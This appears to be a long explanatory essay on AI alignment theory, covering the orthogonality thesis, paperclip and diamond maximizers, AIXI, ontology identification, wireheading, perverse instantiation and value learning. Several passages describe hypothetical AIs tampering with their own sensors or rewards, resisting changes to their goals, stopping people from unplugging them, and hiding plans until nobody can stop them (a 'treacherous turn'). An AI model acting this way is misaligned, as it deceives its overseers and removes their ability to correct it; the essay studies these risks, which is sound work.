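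The rest of their argument depends on that disagreement. Asking which goals are easiest to give a powerful AI makes sense if such an AI is an optimizer with a goal, but if Goertzel was right, people may never build anything like "an AI whose only goal is pi". Muehlhauser referred him to Omohundro's 2007 argument that self-improving systems come to behave like optimizers, and neither man changed his mind. They also never went back to the charge that there was no evidence for the claim that simple goals are easier. Muehlhauser's reply about keeping goals didn't answer it, because that reply applies equally to simple and complicated goals. Goertzel ended by saying that intuition was stronger than reason on both sides, including in his own belief that OpenCog, the AI system he was working on, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

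### Armstrong on what people could build

In 2013, Armstrong considered which goals people could actually give an AI, not just which goals are possible in principle. He assumed that people can build a human-level AI, and argued that they could then build one with a goal similar to any that a human being has ever had. He based this on the range of human motives, since saints, serial killers, role-players and "instinctive accountants" have all existed.

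Armstrong then argued that builders could give AIs a wider range of goals by rewarding an AI for ever more extreme versions of its original goal, combining the goals of several AIs, or introducing random errors into an AI's program and then repairing the damage to its intelligence. They could also build an "anti-agent", whose only aim is to frustrate another agent's plans. He concluded that people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand.

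The pi machine fits this argument only partly. The enthusiasts whom Muehlhauser's reader described are devoted to pi, so an AI could be too. But they also want friends, meals and sleep. An AI modelled on one of them would have human-like values that include a passion for pi, whereas Bostrom's machine has only the goal of calculating pi. To turn the first AI into the second, the builders would have to remove everything except the passion, and Armstrong admitted that operating directly on an AI's goals was the more speculative part of his proposal.

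Armstrong's argument about superintelligence also applies to Goertzel's prediction. If all superintelligent AIs built by humans were to end up with one of a small set of goals, Armstrong argued, then a builder with any other goal would have to fail every time he tried to give it to his AI, even if he expected the failure and did all he could to prevent it. Armstrong also questioned why AIs' goals would converge if builders can't give them the goals they intend, since accidents and faulty programming could widen the range of goals instead of narrowing it. So even if the real world did subvert the pi machine's goal, Goertzel would still need a reason to think that the new goal would be more sensible than, say, calculating the digits of some other number.

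Armstrong's paper is stronger as a reply to Goertzel than as support for the claim that simple goals are easier to build. Armstrong argued that people could build an AI with almost any goal, which doesn't show that some goals are easier to build than others. When he did compare their difficulty, he ranked human goals as the easiest, because humans understand them best. He and Bostrom worked at the same institute and had opposite views about which goals are easiest, but they took similar shortcuts. Bostrom went from "easy to measure" to "easy to build". Armstrong went from "easy to understand" to "easiest to try and implement", even though people can understand a goal very well without being able to instill it in anyone else.

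### From possible to likely

Armstrong wrote that he had not proved the orthogonality thesis for AIs that people could build, and that a real team, with its own methods and aims, would probably focus on a narrow part of the space of goals. He thought the thesis was useful to designers mainly as a warning that a highly intelligent AI won't necessarily have good goals.

Bostrom's readers have not always been as careful as he was, and some of his wording is easy to misread. He first claimed that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. He later defended what he called a weaker claim, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He apparently meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but readers could easily take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely, which is a much stronger claim.

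The critic who blamed the word "orthogonal" for this confusion polled members of an online forum about what the thesis implies. Fourteen of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other, and in a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both polls are too small to show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that the wording of the question matters a great deal.

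The mistake leads to an argument that relies on builders picking an AI's goals at random. The argument is that human-friendly goals make up a tiny part of all possible goals, so an AI is almost certain to have some other goal. But builders choose the goals, and nearly all of them would like an AI that doesn't kill them. Bostrom's forecast in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* relies instead on builders choosing the easiest goal, and he limited it with "may" and with the condition that nobody makes a special effort.

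The ease claim is therefore a claim about practice, like Goertzel's Interdependency Thesis, and how likely it makes a pi machine depends on how much harder it is to build an AI with human values. Suppose ten teams are racing to build a superintelligence, and eight of them would pay up to twice the basic cost to give it human values. If human values add 50 percent to the cost, those eight teams will pay. If human values multiply the cost by 100, none of them will, and all ten will settle for something easier or give up. The ease claim is true in both cases. Bostrom's comparison of two programs doesn't distinguish between them, because it leaves out how hard the rest of the work is.

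An AI could also end up with a pointless goal that nobody chose. In his December 2014 paper, Bostrom wrote that a "random" value, such as his standard example of making paperclips, might result from a failed attempt to load a complex value, or from programmers building an AI without clearly specifying any value. Teams that put in all the extra work to give an AI human values could still end up with such an AI if their attempt failed.

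## Simple goals about physical things, from paperclips to diamonds

Calculating pi is a favourable example for the claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build, because programmers can score the machine on the contents of its own memory, which they built and can find. Paperclips and diamonds are outside the machine, so programmers have to connect its goal to objects it can only infer from its cameras and other sensors. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists the paperclip maker beside the pi calculator as an AI with a simple goal, but having to make that connection makes the paperclip maker much harder to build.

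### Where the paperclip maximizer came from

The paperclip example is nine years older than the claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build than AI with human values. In March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list about an AI devoted to making paperclips. Bostrom (2003) used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that artificial minds need not have human motives. He thought a superintelligence's only goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist attempts to change this goal.

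Later in the essay, Bostrom described how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He did not say what the mistake was. The programmers may have written the wrong goal into the machine, or they may have tried to give it a good goal and ended up with the paperclip goal instead.

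The essay does not claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build than AI with human values. Bostrom thought programmers would not always need to define a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to help work out what they meant. He also recommended building it with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, much like the classical design. He thought this was safer because an AI with this structure that starts out friendly would have reason to stay friendly.

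Popular retellings usually have the programmers choose the goal. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an undated article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a hypothetical machine programmed to get as many paperclips as possible and attributes the disaster to bad programming. In another undated piece, *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun similarly calls the paperclip maximizer a famous thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

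Yudkowsky disputes this reading. LessWrong, an online forum he founded, has a wiki whose editors have rewritten the entry on the example several times. In September 2020 the entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, explained that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such an AI and because paperclips stir up less emotion than curing cancer or winning wars. By April 2023 the entry was titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and described an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips.

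The edit history of Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* shows the order of the changes but not when each was made. An early version credited Bostrom's 2003 essay with the first description of the idea. Editors later traced it to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's posts on the Extropians list. They also added a note on two ways an AI could end up with a bad goal. In an outer alignment failure, people give the AI the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, the AI's internal processes settle on a goal that people didn't give it and that looks completely arbitrary to humans. According to the note, many readers took the paperclip maximizer for an outer failure, although it was originally meant as an inner one. An editor then reworded the note to attribute this claim to Yudkowsky, who had made it since.

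The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" came into use in 2019, so the note describes a 2003 idea in later vocabulary. Yudkowsky's account of what he meant is still plausible, because his 2004 example of an AI that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces also involves a goal that nobody intended. But his account does not settle what Bostrom meant, because the "big mistake" in Bostrom's essay fits both readings, and by December 2014 Bostrom thought an AI might come to want paperclips after a failed attempt to give it a complex value.

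The dispute affects the claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build. If the paperclip maximizer stands for a goal someone chose, it matters how easy that goal is to write down and install. If it stands for a goal nobody intended, the important question is what kinds of goals a faulty process tends to produce.

### From paperclips to diamonds

Someone who wanted to program the goal would first have to choose a version of it. In *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry last updated in October 2025, Yudkowsky gives an "expected paperclip maximizer" a utility function that multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts. A thousand clips that last a year are worth as much as ten that last a century. Bostrom's 2003 version counts the clips the AI manufactures, so that AI could raise its count by melting down its clips and remaking them from the same wire. An early version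 of the wiki entry counts the clips in the AI's collection, which gives the AI a reason to buy other people's clips. The programmers would also have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts.

Yudkowsky chose diamonds to remove this vagueness. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which he wrote in April 2015 and revised that December, poses the problem of specifying a program that would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent (electron-sharing) bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state, so a gram of diamond that lasts two years is worth as much as two grams that last one.

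Leaving out time, the count fits in a few lines of code:

```
def diamond(atoms):
    score = 0
    for atom in atoms:
        carbon_bonds = [b for b in atom.bonds if b.protons == 6]
        if atom.protons == 6 and len(carbon_bonds) == 4:
            score = score + 1
    return score
```

This program is about as short as the one that counts digits of pi. But the pi program takes its input from the machine's memory, while this one needs a list of every atom in a possible future, with all its bonds, and no sensor supplies such a list.

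Yudkowsky let the programmers assume an impossibly large computer, so the program didn't have to be efficient, and he still called the problem extremely hard. He also described an easier version in which nothing can damage the computer and no other agents try to predict what it will do. This removes, for example, the "anvil problem", in which an agent fails to understand that dropping an anvil on its own computer would stop it from thinking. The easier version was also unsolved, and he thought the main difficulty left was probably connecting the goal to the machine's picture of the world. He concluded that the complexity of human values is not the only reason it is hard to give an AI the right goal. A commenter on the page went further and doubted that making diamonds was "much easier than what we really care about".

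### The machine receives only sensor data

An anonymous commenter had made the basic objection to paperclips in 2012, in the comments on the exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel. The commenter imagined a machine with a million sensors, a thousand actuators (devices such as motors that let it act) and enormous computing power, and asked whether anyone had a model of AI that would have real-world goals on such a machine. "The number of paperclips in the universe is not a realizable sensory input," the commenter wrote.

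Suppose the programmers settle for counting the clips that a program recognizes in the camera image. One clip in view gives a score of 1. If the machine puts that clip between two facing mirrors, the image might show 50 clips, raising the score to 50 although there is still only one clip. The commenter joked that such a paperclip maximizer might find "eternal bliss" by putting a paperclip into a mirror box.

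Another participant replied that nobody needs to worry much about a machine that never learns that objects continue to exist when it can't see them. That is fair for a machine that is bad at prediction, but a machine can understand that there is one clip and still have a goal that refers only to the picture.

The commenter also argued that programs can already do powerful optimization inside a simulation, such as designing better microchips, without any goal about the real world. Goals about simulated objects are easy to define, as in an ordinary chess program, because the programmers decide which objects exist and where the program stores them. The commenter thought that even someone with a program that could solve any mathematically defined problem would find it incredibly difficult to make the program maximize paperclips. When someone else suggested that formally describing a paperclip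 maximizer would be dangerous, the commenter dismissed this as a "dog ate my homework" excuse for not having done it.

### Why AIXI does not solve the problem

The best-known mathematical description of a very intelligent agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and rewards, where a reward is a number that arrives on an input channel. It considers every program that could be turning its actions into those inputs, and discards the programs that would have got past inputs wrong. It then chooses the plan with the highest value:

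value(plan) = Σ_q 2^(−length(q)) × reward(q, plan)

where q runs over the remaining programs, length(q) is the length of q in bits, and reward(q, plan) is the total reward that q predicts if AIXI follows the plan. (The full formula also lets AIXI revise its plan as it learns more.) Shorter programs count for more, which makes AIXI prefer simple explanations.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has 2³ = 8 times as much weight, so AIXI in effect gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. A cautious plan earns 9 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is, so it is worth 8/9 × 9 = 8. A bold plan earns 0 if the shorter program is right and 90 if the longer one is, so it is worth 1/9 × 90 = 10, and AIXI chooses it.

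No real computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. AIXI-tl, the finite version, considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. According to LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, an entry on how to connect a goal to a world model, a goal about diamonds would be hard to specify even with unlimited computing power, because AIXI treats its programs as black boxes. The programmers know what a program's outputs mean, because those outputs have to match the signal from the webcam. They have no general rule for finding diamonds anywhere else in a program, even in one that contains a perfect model of every atom.

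In an extreme example from the entry, one successful program might simulate a large universe in which an intelligent civilization evolves and decides to predict AIXI's webcam. To measure how much diamond exists, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, work out how its members think and locate whatever concept they have of diamond. Even then, the method would work only if they had calculated how much diamond there is in the world outside AIXI.

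AIXI can maximize only functions of its own inputs. The programmers could reward it for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it might then build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

### Finding carbon in a world model that changes

The programmers could replace the black boxes with a world model they understand. *Ontology identification* imagines people who, like scientists around 1900, know about atoms but not what atoms contain. They build a version called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of indivisible atoms. Its code represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The `diamond` program would need only a small change to work on this model, because the machine now contains the list of atoms.

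The real universe does not match the model, because atoms have parts. When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that carbon atoms contain protons, because none of the universes it considers contains protons. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling AIXI-atomic's webcam. It will therefore try to make diamonds in the outside universe where it believes this computer exists. The entry does not predict what the machine would actually do.

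The same thing happens to an AI that considers universes with protons but gives them all a utility of zero because they contain no indivisible carbon. Suppose it puts the probability of indivisible atoms at one in a million. One plan would turn a mountain into what people call diamond, but would make no diamond if atoms were indivisible, so its expected utility is zero. Another plan would make nothing in the world as people know it, but would make one gram of diamond if atoms were indivisible. Its expected utility is 0.000001 × 5 × 10²² = 5 × 10¹⁶, so the AI chooses it.

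A sensible person would simply decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The entry calls this step "utility rebinding", and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. The broader problem of connecting a goal to a world model whose contents nobody can foresee is ontology identification. (An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.)

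Modern programmers know about protons, so they would not make this particular mistake. But even if physics holds no more surprises of this kind, an AI with limited computing power would face the same problem. It could not track every atom, so it would have to use several levels of description, such as wings for designing an aeroplane and atoms for doing chemistry. Suppose the AI finds it more efficient to store a diamond as "a three-gram crystal" than as a list of atoms. The `diamond` program would find no atoms in that description and return 0, so a large diamond would become worthless to the AI just because the AI had changed how it stored the information.

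Rebinding can also involve a judgment about what matters. Carbon-14 has the same six protons as ordinary carbon but two more neutrons, and it forms the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but someone who had never heard of neutrons could not have decided in advance whether to include it. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, and may draw on many other values to do so. If rebinding a goal always requires decisions like this, then a simple goal may not stay simple.

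The entry suggests several approaches. Programmers could limit the AI to models written in a language they can read, then search each new model for something with the structure of carbon. They could also define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Christiano found that this definition could fail if distant superintelligences simulated many copies of the AI and sent them pictures, because the most probable cause of any picture would then be whatever the superintelligences wanted. The AI could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would first have to find them in its new model, which raises the same problem.

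A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontology identification is a collection of different problems, some much easier than others. If so, programmers might be able to handle a change in the level of detail, such as when an AI's model of a crystal no longer includes individual atoms, without a formula for every possible discovery in physics.

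### An AI that alters its own inputs

Even an AI with an accurate model of the world may be able to satisfy its goal by interfering with its own sensors. Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People may intend each reward to stand for a diamond, but the agent's goal is the reward itself, so it has reason to wirehead instead of making diamonds. In an online argument between Welch and Tyler (2011), Curt Welch complained that Dewey had ignored existing research on reinforcement learning, but agreed that a reward maximizer would take control of its own reward if it became intelligent enough.

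Dewey proposed that the agent calculate its own score with a utility function instead of receiving it from outside. The function can take into account everything the agent has done and observed. Suppose that in one history the agent opens a drawer and sees 10 diamonds, and in another it tapes a photograph of a million diamonds over its camera lens. A program that counts diamonds in the camera image gives the second history a higher score, but a utility function over whole histories can give it a score of zero because the record includes the taping.

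The programmers would still have to write a function that recognizes every such trick, including tricks that the AI pays somebody else to carry out. Dewey proposed agents called value learners, which start out uncertain about the right utility function and learn about it from evidence. A value learner scores a history h by averaging over the candidates:

score(h) = Σ_U P(U|h) × U(h)

where P(U|h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything in the history. Suppose a value learner gives a probability of 0.9 to the function that ignores taped photographs and 0.1 to the one that counts every diamond in the image. Opening the drawer scores 10, since both functions agree about it. Taping the photograph scores 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, so the AI reaches for the tape. If the programmers rescale each function so that its best outcome is worth 1, the drawer scores about 0.9 and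 the photograph 0.1, and the AI opens the drawer. The design can therefore work, but somebody has to choose the candidate functions, the scale and the rule for what counts as evidence.

Some writers assumed that switching from reward to utility was straightforward. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong post about AIXI, proposed replacing the reward with a utility function that assigns a value to every possible future history, so that the agent would optimize actual patterns in its environment. A commenter replied, "If only the problem was that easy." The history contains only the agent's actions and observations, so the utility function must still include a way to infer from them what is happening in the environment.

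Other writers assumed an AI for which somebody had already solved the problem. A note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* explains that the paper is about a future AI with a utility function over "states of affairs", not the reinforcement learning agents of its day, which might hijack their own reward and might never become superintelligent because they do not model themselves. Much of the literature on paperclip maximizers makes the same assumption, often without stating it. The assumption is reasonable when arguing about how such a machine would behave, but it leaves out the hardest part of building one.

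An AI whose only goal is a certain picture or reward could still be dangerous. It would have reason to stop anyone from taking away its mirror box, just as Omohundro's chess robot had reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. But it would not make paperclips, and its builders would have failed to give it the simple goal they chose.

### Strong orthogonality and the ease claim

These obstacles seem to conflict with Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the version last updated in February 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that the existence of an agent with a given goal involves "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond working out how to achieve the goal. An earlier version referred to difficulty in creating such an agent, which implies that an AI that wants diamonds should be no harder to build than one that is equally good at making diamonds for some other reason. The diamond problem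 is evidence against this. The later wording is only about what an agent would be like if it existed.

Under the later wording, the strong form and the ease claim can both be true. A finished diamond maximizer and a finished AI that wants humans to flourish could be equally good at science, even if one took much longer to build.

Somebody building an AI from scratch has to give it both the concept of a paperclip and the motive to make paperclips. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips leaves this problem out, because the people in it already know what a paperclip is and already want the money. If the aliens paid for diamonds instead, these people would still recognize diamonds after learning about protons, and they would understand that the aliens won't pay for photographs of diamonds.

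The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction between two of Yudkowsky's pages. As evidence for orthogonality, he cited formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that optimize "any given goal". Yet on the diamond page he wrote that nobody knows how to make a lot of diamond even with unlimited computing power. Both statements can be true if a "given" goal is one already expressed as a utility function in terms of the agent's own world model. The formulas take that function as an input, and the diamond problem is how to write one for diamond.

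Yudkowsky's orthogonality page also contains an unfinished note that some utility functions might be much harder to build and test than others. It mentions Christiano's concern that people might only be able to build AIs with goals about sensory data. If he is right, people can build neither a diamond maximizer nor an AI that cares about human beings. The easiest goals to build would then be about rewards and pictures, and an AI with the goal of making paperclips could not be built, even though "make paperclips" is a short instruction.

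A later proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), describes how training might produce an AI that values diamonds. A note added that December stresses that the plan is not meant to produce a diamond maximizer.

The claim that simple goals are easier still holds in a weaker form. If somebody solved ontology identification, programmers could finish the diamond goal with a few more lines of code, but they would still need to describe human values or have the AI learn them. That gap might be smaller than it looks, because *Ontology identification* suggests that an AI's programmers may be among the easier things for it to locate in its world model, since they caused its code. An instruction to find those people and do what they want would be much shorter than a list of everything they value, although it would leave open what "want" means. But a short definition of diamond is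 of little use until somebody finds a way to connect a goal to things in the world, and programmers would also need that connection to give an AI human values.

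## Why Bostrom thought human happiness could not be coded

In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants to give an AI the goal of human happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that scores each possible world in proportion to the happiness in it. A programmer who wants an AI to make diamonds can at least define a diamond exactly, but nobody can define happiness that exactly. Bostrom thought justice, freedom, human rights and democracy would pose the same problem.

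As Bostrom pointed out, the programmer can't simply list every possible world with a score beside it. Even if 300 yes-or-no facts were enough to describe a world, there would be 2³⁰⁰ worlds, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the programmer has to write a rule that works out the score from a description of the world. A first attempt might look like this:

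```
def U(world):
    return sum(happiness(person) for person in people(world))
```

Python has `sum` but not `people` or `happiness`, so the programmer has to define both. Defining happiness in other words doesn't help if those words are just as abstract. Bostrom's example is "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", which leaves the programmer with enjoyment, potentialities and human nature still to define. The programmer has to keep defining terms until only things a computer can handle directly remain, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. The program that counts digits of pi can be written in those terms in a few lines.

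To write `people`, the programmer must decide whether someone in an irreversible coma counts, and whether a digital copy of a person does. Even `sum` commits the programmer to a moral view. Ten billion people scoring 2 each have a total of 20 billion, while two billion scoring 9 each have a total of 18 billion, so this AI would prefer the larger and much less happy population.

### Why hedonism is not simple enough

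The programmer might look for a moral theory that is easier to code. Bostrom considered this in chapter 9, which is about the control problem. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes this as the problem engineers face when they create a superintelligence or the system that will become one. Bostrom tested the idea with hedonism because it is about as simple as moral theories get. It calls for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible.

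Bostrom argued that coding this line would require answers to questions that philosophers of mind have not settled. The programmer would have to know which brain states are pleasures, whether there are pleasures that nobody consciously feels, and whether two exact copies of the same brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. The answer to the last question could decide what the AI does with the planet. If each copy adds pleasure, the AI has a reason to find one very pleasant brain state and fill every computer it can build with copies of it, but if extra copies add nothing, it has no reason to make a second one.

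A careless programmer could pick any answer, just as they could when deciding which disks count for the pi machine. But a pi machine that counts the wrong disk still stores digits of pi, while a machine built to maximize pleasure, if given the wrong account of pleasure, may fill the world with something nobody experiences.

### Making people happy with electrodes

Bostrom also argued that an AI could satisfy the terms of its goal in a way that defeats the intentions of the people who set it, which he called perverse instantiation. He began with the goal "make us smile", which an AI could achieve by paralysing people's faces into permanent grins. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he then supposed that the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, and the AI responds by stimulating the part of the brain that controls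 them.

The programmers might decide they should have aimed at happiness itself rather than its outward signs. The AI, told to make people happy, then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom added that the AI might find it more efficient to upload people's minds to computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, record the resulting bliss and play it on a loop. It could then save computing power by looking up stored answers instead of repeating calculations, or by having many minds share most of the same machinery.

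Suppose a data centre can run 1,000 complete digital minds, each with a happiness score of 10, for a total of 10,000. If the AI strips out everything a mind doesn't need for bliss, and each mind then uses one percent of the hardware it used before, the same data centre can run 100,000 minds, for a total of 1,000,000. The AI will strip the minds down as long as its definition of `people` still counts what is left as a person.

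Bostrom expected readers to object that a superintelligence would surely know that nobody meant this. He replied that the AI may well understand this and still go ahead, because the programmers gave it the goal of making people happy, not the goal of carrying out their wishes. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only as a means to that goal, for example to work out how to keep them satisfied until they can no longer interfere.

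This makes the fault hard to find by testing, as Yudkowsky had argued about the AI trained on smiles. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy serves the sponsor better as its abilities grow. Once it can implant electrodes, it does that instead, or hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called such a change a treacherous turn. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on his chapter about these failures, adds that they can happen only after a team has succeeded in building an extremely competent agent, and that the team gets no second try.

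The electrode example is weaker evidence about happiness itself than it seems, because many people would deny that the sponsor, whom Bostrom calls a "grinning idiot", is happy in the full sense of the word. If they are right, the AI pursued a much simpler goal, activity in the pleasure centres, rather than finding a loophole in the goal of happiness. The programmers wrote down the simpler goal because they couldn't write the real one, so their attempt to code a complex goal produced a machine with a fairly simple one.

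### Moral theories as instructions to a genie

Two years before Bostrom's book, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm considered a series of moral theories as goals for a very powerful machine. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, they imagined an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told, even polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie can use methods nobody expects, and it follows only exact specifications, without common sense to fill the gaps.

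Hedonism fails under both definitions of pleasure that they considered. Some neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine that maximizes this gloss could rebuild people's brains so that they add as much of it as possible to the sensation of lying motionless on the ground. If the programmers define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind, the machine could make trillions of tiny minds and turn each one's signal up to the maximum. A machine that only minimizes suffering would best achieve its goal by killing everyone painlessly.

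A machine given the seemingly safer goal of satisfying people's desires could not satisfy them all, because desires conflict between people and often within one person. It would meet its goal better by changing the desires, perhaps by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm also considered rules. If programmers place the rules outside the machine's goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles and look for ways around them. If programmers make the rules part of its goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human", which brings back the original problem.

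They called these examples "intuition pumps" and admitted that they had not tested many other theories. But each failed theory leaves out something that people care about, and a machine with enough power will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. The argument applies less strongly to a machine that has little power or that people can still correct.

They looked to psychology for firmer evidence. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some said they liked her smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. If people are this unreliable about their own preferences, a programmer can't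 find out what human values are just by asking people to list them.

Muehlhauser and Helm dismissed the idea that a machine could learn ethics from examples. They relied on the story of the army's tank detector, which is an urban legend, and concluded that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe. Rather than have programmers write out people's present values, they recommended something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and suggested that values improved in this way might be simpler and easier to specify. If they are right, the gap between human values and simple goals is smaller than it looks, though someone would still have to specify how to improve the values.

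### Ways to give an AI human values

By chapter 12, Bostrom had concluded that explicitly coding a complete human goal was "hopelessly out of reach," and he went on to discuss several methods that don't require a complete written definition. Readers were still arguing in 2025 about what he had assumed, but he did consider machines that learn their values.

Most of these methods face a timing problem. A weak AI may be unable to represent a goal such as happiness at all, while a superintelligent AI can represent it but may resist attempts to change its motives. *Superintelligence 20* asks why the AI can't be switched on only after it can understand human values. It suggests that an AI has to interact with the world for a time to acquire the necessary concepts, and that it needs some motives to do so.

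Evolution gave humans their values, so programmers might breed AIs and keep the ones that behave well. Bostrom worried that a powerful search finds whatever passes the test, which may not be what the programmers wanted. The process could also create and discard enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer.

In reinforcement learning, programmers could reward an AI for acting on human values, but Bostrom, like Dewey, thought the AI's final goal would be the reward itself. The philosopher Steve Petersen has suggested using many reward signals at once, since an AI would find it harder to cheat all of them than any one. Humans evolved something similar, with separate rewards for eating, mating and other behavior that led them to reproduce. But Petersen conceded that this helps less if the AI can redesign itself and set every signal to its maximum.

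Another of Bostrom's methods, associative value accretion, copies the way people seem to acquire values. A child starts with some inborn machinery and develops particular loves and loyalties through experience. The machinery is complicated, and an AI with a rough copy of it might respond to the same experiences by acquiring quite different values. The AI might also switch the machinery off to keep new values from interfering with its present ones. Bostrom noted that people don't do this, partly because they aren't well described as utility maximizers. The reading group's notes include the question of why that description should fit an AI so much better. If it doesn't, this method is more promising than he thought.

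In motivational scaffolding, programmers first give the AI a fairly simple goal so that it can run and learn about the world. When its concepts are good enough to express human values, the programmers replace the simple goal with those values. The AI may resist, because the simple goal is its final goal and replacing it would defeat that goal. One remedy is to make the AI's only goal to have that goal replaced by another. Bostrom thought motivational scaffolding might hold considerable promise.

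Value learning gives the AI a final goal that it doesn't yet fully know. Bostrom's AI-VL model builds on Dewey's value learners, which average the scores of several candidate utility functions. AI-VL weighs the candidates separately in each world that an action might lead to. A separate rule, the value criterion, defines which function is the "right" one, and the programmers have to supply it.

Bostrom illustrated the idea with a sealed envelope. Programmers write down some values, seal them in an envelope and give the AI the goal of realizing whatever values are inside. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the envelope contains "comfort" and a 30 percent chance that it contains "freedom". A plan devoted to comfort scores 10 if the word is "comfort" and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 7. A plan devoted to freedom likewise has an expected score of 3. Opening the envelope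 first takes some time but scores 9 either way, so the AI opens it. This gives the AI a reason to learn which values are inside, and learning them doesn't change its goal, which was always to realize those values.

Human values aren't written down somewhere for an AI to look up, so programmers must tell it what to look for. Bostrom called AI-VL, his formal model of a value-learning AI, "wildly computationally intractable", and nobody had a value criterion to put into it. *Superintelligence 21* lists as topics for future research what range of utility functions the AI should consider and what it should treat as evidence about them. Value learning therefore replaces a long definition of happiness with shorter instructions for finding one, but programmers must still write those instructions in code.

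### Would a clever machine see the mistake?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought giving a superintelligence human values would be easier than Bostrom claimed. Bostrom had compared defining values to computer vision, which took decades of work although people see without effort. Davis answered that a superintelligence must already have solved computer vision, along with everything else that takes understanding. To be the master manipulator Bostrom feared, it would also need a good grasp of what people consider moral. Davis asked why it should be hard to get a machine that understands morality to follow it. He proposed picking some admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't tamper with their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

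One reader pointed out that the AI might rewrite the biographies that describe these people. Another replied that this is avoidable if the goal refers to the people themselves and not to the books. But Davis's proposal gives no method for making the AI follow what it understands. Programmers still have to connect the AI's motives to the part of its knowledge that represents disapproval.

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, objected more aggressively. He argued that a machine that couldn't distinguish maximizing human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about most other things too, and would never become powerful. Rob Bensinger replied in a 2013 post, *The genie knows but doesn't care*, that the machine could understand the programmers' wishes perfectly and still not act on them, because its code gave it a different goal.

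A commenter on the post illustrated the difference with a program that is supposed to hit a tennis ball. It calculates exactly where the ball will go, but because of a wrong instruction it always moves the racket out of the way. Better predictions would make it better at missing. Its prediction of the ball's path is correct, but the programmers wrongly believe they have written a program that hits the ball.

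Bensinger also distinguished the seed AI from the superintelligence it becomes. A superintelligence could work out what its makers meant by "be friendly", but they have to write the seed's goals before the superintelligence exists. If they write "once you understand friendliness, adopt it", the seed needs some way to recognize friendliness, and any mistake in that method will carry over to the superintelligence.

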